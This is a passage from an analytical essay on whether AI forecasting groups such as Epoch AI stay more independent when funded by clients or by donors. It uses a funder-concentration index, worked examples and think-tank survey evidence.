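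Two forecasts can differ for honest reasons, so one check proves little. If the paid forecast favoured the client in nine checks out of ten, chance would be a poor explanation, since that happens only about 1% of the time when neither side is biased. But ten checks at that rate require 50 reports. Epoch AI lists 12 paid jobs dated wholly or partly to 2025, not all of them forecasts, so it would need more than four years to complete ten checks. To see a pattern within a year, it would have to pay for a second opinion on nearly every job. If both groups relied on the same mistaken assumption about AI progress, their forecasts would agree and the check would not reveal the error.

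## Is earned revenue more independent than philanthropy?

A forecasting group that can't afford second opinions on its paid work could refuse clients and rely on donations, but donors can also withdraw their support. The arguments for preferring one kind of income to the other rest on assumptions that are true of only some clients and donors.

### The case for clients

Each payer has less influence over a group that has several. Suppose a group has 20 staff and spends $5 million a year. If ten clients each pay $500,000, the group can refuse one client's unreasonable demand and lose only two jobs. If one donor pays $4 million, refusing could mean losing 16 jobs, and the director knows this even if the donor never demands anything.

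Ten clients protect the group's independence only if they want different things, and ten AI companies might all want the same thing. More clients also mean more proposals, meetings and reports. At 15 days a client, ten clients would take 150 days a year, most of one researcher's time. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager draw on their review of decades of research and report that varied income sometimes helps nonprofits' finances, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. They call it an open question whether having many funders is better than having one.

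A client who needs an accurate forecast has a reason to reward accuracy. A fund that loses money on a bad estimate of chip sales can look for a better forecaster, while a donor may never check. But the fund can only judge forecasts whose outcomes are known before it decides whether to renew the contract. Some clients want support for their plans more than accuracy, as Siegel found when he sold prediction markets to companies. Donors can need accuracy too, as Coefficient Giving does when it uses Epoch AI's numbers to choose its AI grants.

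Earned revenue can also leave a surplus for work that nobody wants to buy. If a group sells $2 million of advice that costs $1.7 million to provide, it could spend the remaining $300,000 on a researcher studying an unpopular subject, without a funder's permission.

A 15% fall in sales would eliminate the surplus if costs stayed the same. The surplus is also an unreliable way to pay for the work that clients dislike most. A group that spent its profits on showing that AI companies were buying too many chips might have no profits the following year. General support from a donor could pay for the same researcher without the group having to sell $2 million of advice first.

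### What clients won't pay for

The main objections to earned revenue concern which questions a group studies and who can read the answers. Clients often pay for private answers, and a hedge fund may value a forecast because nobody else has it.

Forecasting groups can still publish work they do for clients. Epoch AI gave ARIA a private report but released the data publicly, and its work for the electricity research body EPRI produced a joint report. Donors can also receive information that the public doesn't. FRI has shared the details of its influence on decisions mainly with its funders.

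Paid questions also take up staff time. Even when a client doesn't interfere, researchers with a client's deadline to meet will put off work that no client is paying for. The Think Tank Initiative (2008–2019) gave 43 policy research groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America mostly general support. *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) reports that some East African groups used the money to put senior researchers on badly funded projects, so that they, rather than their donors, framed the questions. When the programme ended, some groups went back to relying on consultancy.

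Those groups wanted to keep donors, not clients, from framing the questions. A grant for a named project ties up staff much as a contract does, so the useful distinction is between money given to answer a specific question and money that isn't. A client's question may also be better than the group's own. A utility deciding whether to build a power station will ask about electricity demand in one region by one date, and the answer could be more useful to the public than another estimate of when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

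The hardest objection to answer is that few buyers want work on distant or catastrophic outcomes. Suppose a $500,000 study would reduce the world's expected losses from an AI-assisted pandemic by $10 million. A company that makes up 0.1% of the world economy would avoid about $10,000 of those losses, so it wouldn't buy the study, even though the benefit to the world is 20 times the price.

Governments have more reason to buy such work, because they act for many of the people who would suffer. The EU already pays for scenarios of how AI might contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In the same example, a country with a quarter of the world economy would avoid $2.5 million of losses, but one with 3% would avoid only $300,000, so it might wait for a larger country to pay. Donors have filled much of this gap, for example by paying for FRI's forecasts of nuclear war and other disasters.

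### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same sum, often called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, can be worked out for a group's payers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one payer's share of the group's income. The index is 1 if a single payer provides all the income, and 1/n if n payers provide equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same concentration.

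The table shows the calculation for two invented groups. Group A has one large donor and four small payers. Group B has a donor, two AI companies, an investment fund and a government.

| Income | Working | Index | Equal payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: donor 80%, four payers at 5% | 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| B: donor 40%, AI companies 20% and 15%, fund 15%, government 10% | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 | 0.255 | 3.9 |
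| B, with the AI companies and the fund counted as one payer | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Epoch AI's listed gifts, which leave out its client income, would score about 0.91.

The third row matters because AI companies and funds that invest in AI tend to have good and bad years together. Suppose each of the three that pay Group B has a one in five chance of halving its research budget in a given year. If their decisions were unrelated, all three would do so in the same year less than 1% of the time. If a slump in AI spending caused all three cuts, they would happen together once every five years on average. Group B would then lose $1.25 million of a $5 million budget, enough for about five people at Epoch AI's average spending per employee.

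The three payers' budgets may be only partly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated), Group B's index becomes 0.255 + 0.165ρ, where 0.165 is twice the sum of the pairwise products of the three payers' shares. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.34. Nobody will know the correlation exactly, but a group can publish the index for both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1.

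RAND's index depends heavily on how its federal clients are grouped. They contribute about 0.50 if the federal government counts as one payer, but about 0.19 if the national security agencies, the health department, Homeland Security and its other federal clients count as four.

The value of a group's savings can also depend on the AI industry, as with Epoch AI's AI and semiconductor stocks. A group that holds such stocks should keep enough in other assets, such as government bonds, to replace lost fees.

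### What the index leaves out

A payer that provides a small share of a group's income can still block an important finding. If a client that provides 5% of the income is the only source of evidence on a dangerous model, and its contract forbids publication, the group can't publish that evidence, whoever provides the other 95%. The maker of Synthroid must have provided only a tiny part of the University of California's income, yet it kept Betty Dong's study from being published for years.

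A group that gets 80% of its funding from one donor would be in trouble if the donor left, but its conclusions could still be entirely its own. The donor might read the annual report, ask no questions and renew its grant.

The index can also improve when a group loses income. Suppose Group A's donor cuts its grant from $4 million to $2 million, while the four small payers still pay $250,000 each. The index improves from 0.65 to 0.47, even though the group has lost 40% of its income.

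Taking on clients could reduce a forecasting group's donations, because donors may decide that a group with customers no longer needs their support. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, feels he has already contributed and ignores a fundraising appeal. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 donation.

Reserves also affect independence. A group with two years' spending saved can more safely risk offending a donor who provides 80% of its income than a group with five equal sources of income and eight weeks' spending saved can risk offending one of them. According to On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report*, which summarises early results from its survey of policy research groups, 40% held less than three months of reserves.

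### Donors have opinions too

Donors, like clients, select groups whose views suit them. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes will tend to look for groups that take them seriously.

Donors also influence one another. Michael Hartmann worked for almost 20 years at the Bradley Foundation, a conservative grantmaker in Milwaukee. In the Quincy Institute panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), he said that foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them. Staff took comfort from the names of other foundations, or treated an unexpected name as a warning. If five foundations each provide 16% of a group's income partly because the others do, one withdrawal could lead the others to withdraw. The five add 0.128 to the index if counted separately, but 0.64 if counted as one donor, the same as Group A's donor.

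Donors change strategy, as Coefficient Giving did when it wound down its Forecasting Fund. The Center for Global Development, a think tank on poverty and aid, describes many philanthropies moving from large unrestricted grants to smaller grants for projects, often in poorer countries. That may be a better use of the money, but it doesn't help a group that hired staff based on the old grants.

A foundation that gives general support normally has no right to approve drafts, own the results or forbid publication, while many clients ask for all three. The foundation can influence a group mainly through its decision on whether to renew the grant, and there is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving has used renewals to change what Epoch AI concludes. FrontierMath, however, is a documented case in which a client's terms kept readers from learning something they needed to know.

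### Gifts from AI fortunes

The difference between donors and clients may shrink as more charitable money comes from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's stock market listing, for example, has made it easier for its employees and early investors, such as Coefficient Giving's funder Dustin Moskovitz, to turn shares into donations.

A foundation that has sold its AI shares has no more financial stake in AI than one funded by another industry. A foundation that still holds them gains when investors expect fast progress and has less to give when they don't. If Group B's 40% donor still held AI shares, it would be grouped with the AI companies and the fund. Those four payers would provide 90% of the income, and the index would be 0.82. Group B would then be more exposed to a single slump in AI than Group A is to one donor, despite having five payers of four kinds.

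Donors with AI fortunes don't all want to hear the same thing. Some want AI companies to slow down, and may pay for forecasts that lower the value of their own shares.

Donor-advised funds can remove some of the conflict. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Once the charity has sold the shares, the donor has no personal profit from them to protect and can't take the money back, but can still decide when to recommend the next grant. Epoch AI's list marks three gifts, worth $1.1 million together, as coming through such accounts. A group could ask other large donors whether they still hold AI shares and publish the answers beside their gifts.

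### General support and project grants

If independence depends on whether the funder sets the research question, groups with general support should be visibly more independent than groups that rely on project grants. The evidence, all from outside AI forecasting, only partly supports this. On Think Tanks, which studies and advises policy research groups, asks them in a yearly survey to describe their own funding and problems. The surveys didn't compare what groups published with what their funders wanted.

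*State of the Sector Report 2024* (González Hernando, 2024) draws on answers from 297 groups in 95 countries. Groups with more general support had more staff on contracts of at least two years and spent less time raising money. They had more kinds of funder but relied more heavily on their largest one. General support may therefore give a group more choice over its work but make losing its largest funder more dangerous.

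*State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) found fewer advantages in the following year's survey, which had 333 respondents. "Indirect costs" in the table are expenses not tied to a project, such as rent and accounting.

| Measure | Mostly general support | Mostly project grants | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median indirect costs, as a share of project costs | 30% | 20% | Yes |
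| Median monthly pay of leaders | $4,000 | $2,250 | Yes |
| Would benefit from help with fundraising | 62% | 76% | No |
| Staff numbers, contract length and total income | Similar | Similar | No |

The difference in leaders' pay partly reflects differences between countries. General support was the main income of 37% of groups in high-income countries and fewer than 10% in low-income countries, where salaries are lower. Groups chose whether to take part, so neither year's results necessarily describe the whole field.

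Funding problems change what some groups work on. Among the 116 groups whose income had fallen in the past year, 24% had refocused to match funders' priorities and 26% had tried to increase their earned income. The survey doesn't show whether groups that sold more services kept more control over what they studied.

On the same Quincy Institute panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks argued that the structure of funding affects a group's autonomy more than its source. Short project grants leave little time for a group to develop its own ideas, even when they come from several donors. She also thought it mattered whether the funder had posed the research question. Her view is a reasonable reading of the 2024 survey, but respondents judged their own freedom, and people who have adapted to a funder may not feel restricted.

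The Think Tank Initiative is better evidence of how groups use general support, because its evaluators followed grantees for years. Grantees consistently told Christoplos and colleagues that the money gave them a strong sense of independence. Young researchers could develop subjects no donor had asked about. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and grantees had a reason to praise the programme.

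The Hewlett Foundation argues that general support makes think tanks less likely to be accused of favouring their funders. It also argues that funders who pay only for a research product are free-riding on the institution that produces it. Hewlett is a funder defending a way of giving, but the free-riding argument is sound.

General support can also leave a group unprepared for when it ends. On Think Tanks suggested that this support let some of the initiative's grantees put off changing how they earned money. The evaluators thought this might be true of a few, but that the programme had provided too small a share of income for most groups to ignore the problem. One grantee said that "our suit became too large". The groups with the most secure finances when the programme ended were mainly those that had been fairly secure when it began, often because they had endowments.

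A group can use the time to find other income. *Positioning think tanks for policy influence*, an account by IDRC, the Canadian agency behind the initiative, gives the example of IPAR, a Senegalese group that was newly registered when it joined. The initiative's share of IPAR's funding fell from 70% to 12% as the group added membership fees, other grants and work for private companies. The initiative's contribution to IPAR's concentration index therefore fell from 0.49 to about 0.01.

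Most groups don't get to choose between a long, unrestricted grant and client work. According to On Think Tanks' *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines* (2026), early results from this year's survey show that only 18% rely mainly on general support, while 70% rely on project grants of two years or less. About 29% now sell services.

### When each is safer

Client income threatens a group's independence least when its forecasts can soon be checked and its buyers would lose from errors in opposite directions. For example, a group could sell a forecast of next year's electricity demand from data centres to both utilities, which might build too much if the forecast were too high, and data-centre companies, which might run short of power if it were too low. The group would still need the right to publish and enough savings to lose its largest client for a year without laying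 anyone off.

Gifts are safer than client revenue for forecasts about 2035, for disasters that no company can profit from predicting, and for reports that would offend every likely client. The grant should be unrestricted and last several years, and the donor should promise a final year of funding if it decides to leave. An endowment gives a group more independence, because the donor can't refuse to renew it. But to spend $5 million a year by drawing 5%, a group would need $100 million, about twice what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI since 2022.

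A group that wants both kinds of income should look for clients while it still has a grant, because it can then turn down bad terms. If it waits until the grant ends, it may have to accept a confidentiality clause to pay the next month's salaries.

Philanthropic grants can also come with narrow questions and short deadlines. A group with a 12-month grant to study a topic the donor chose, and no assurance of renewal, may be less independent than a group working on commission under a contract that requires it to publish the answer.
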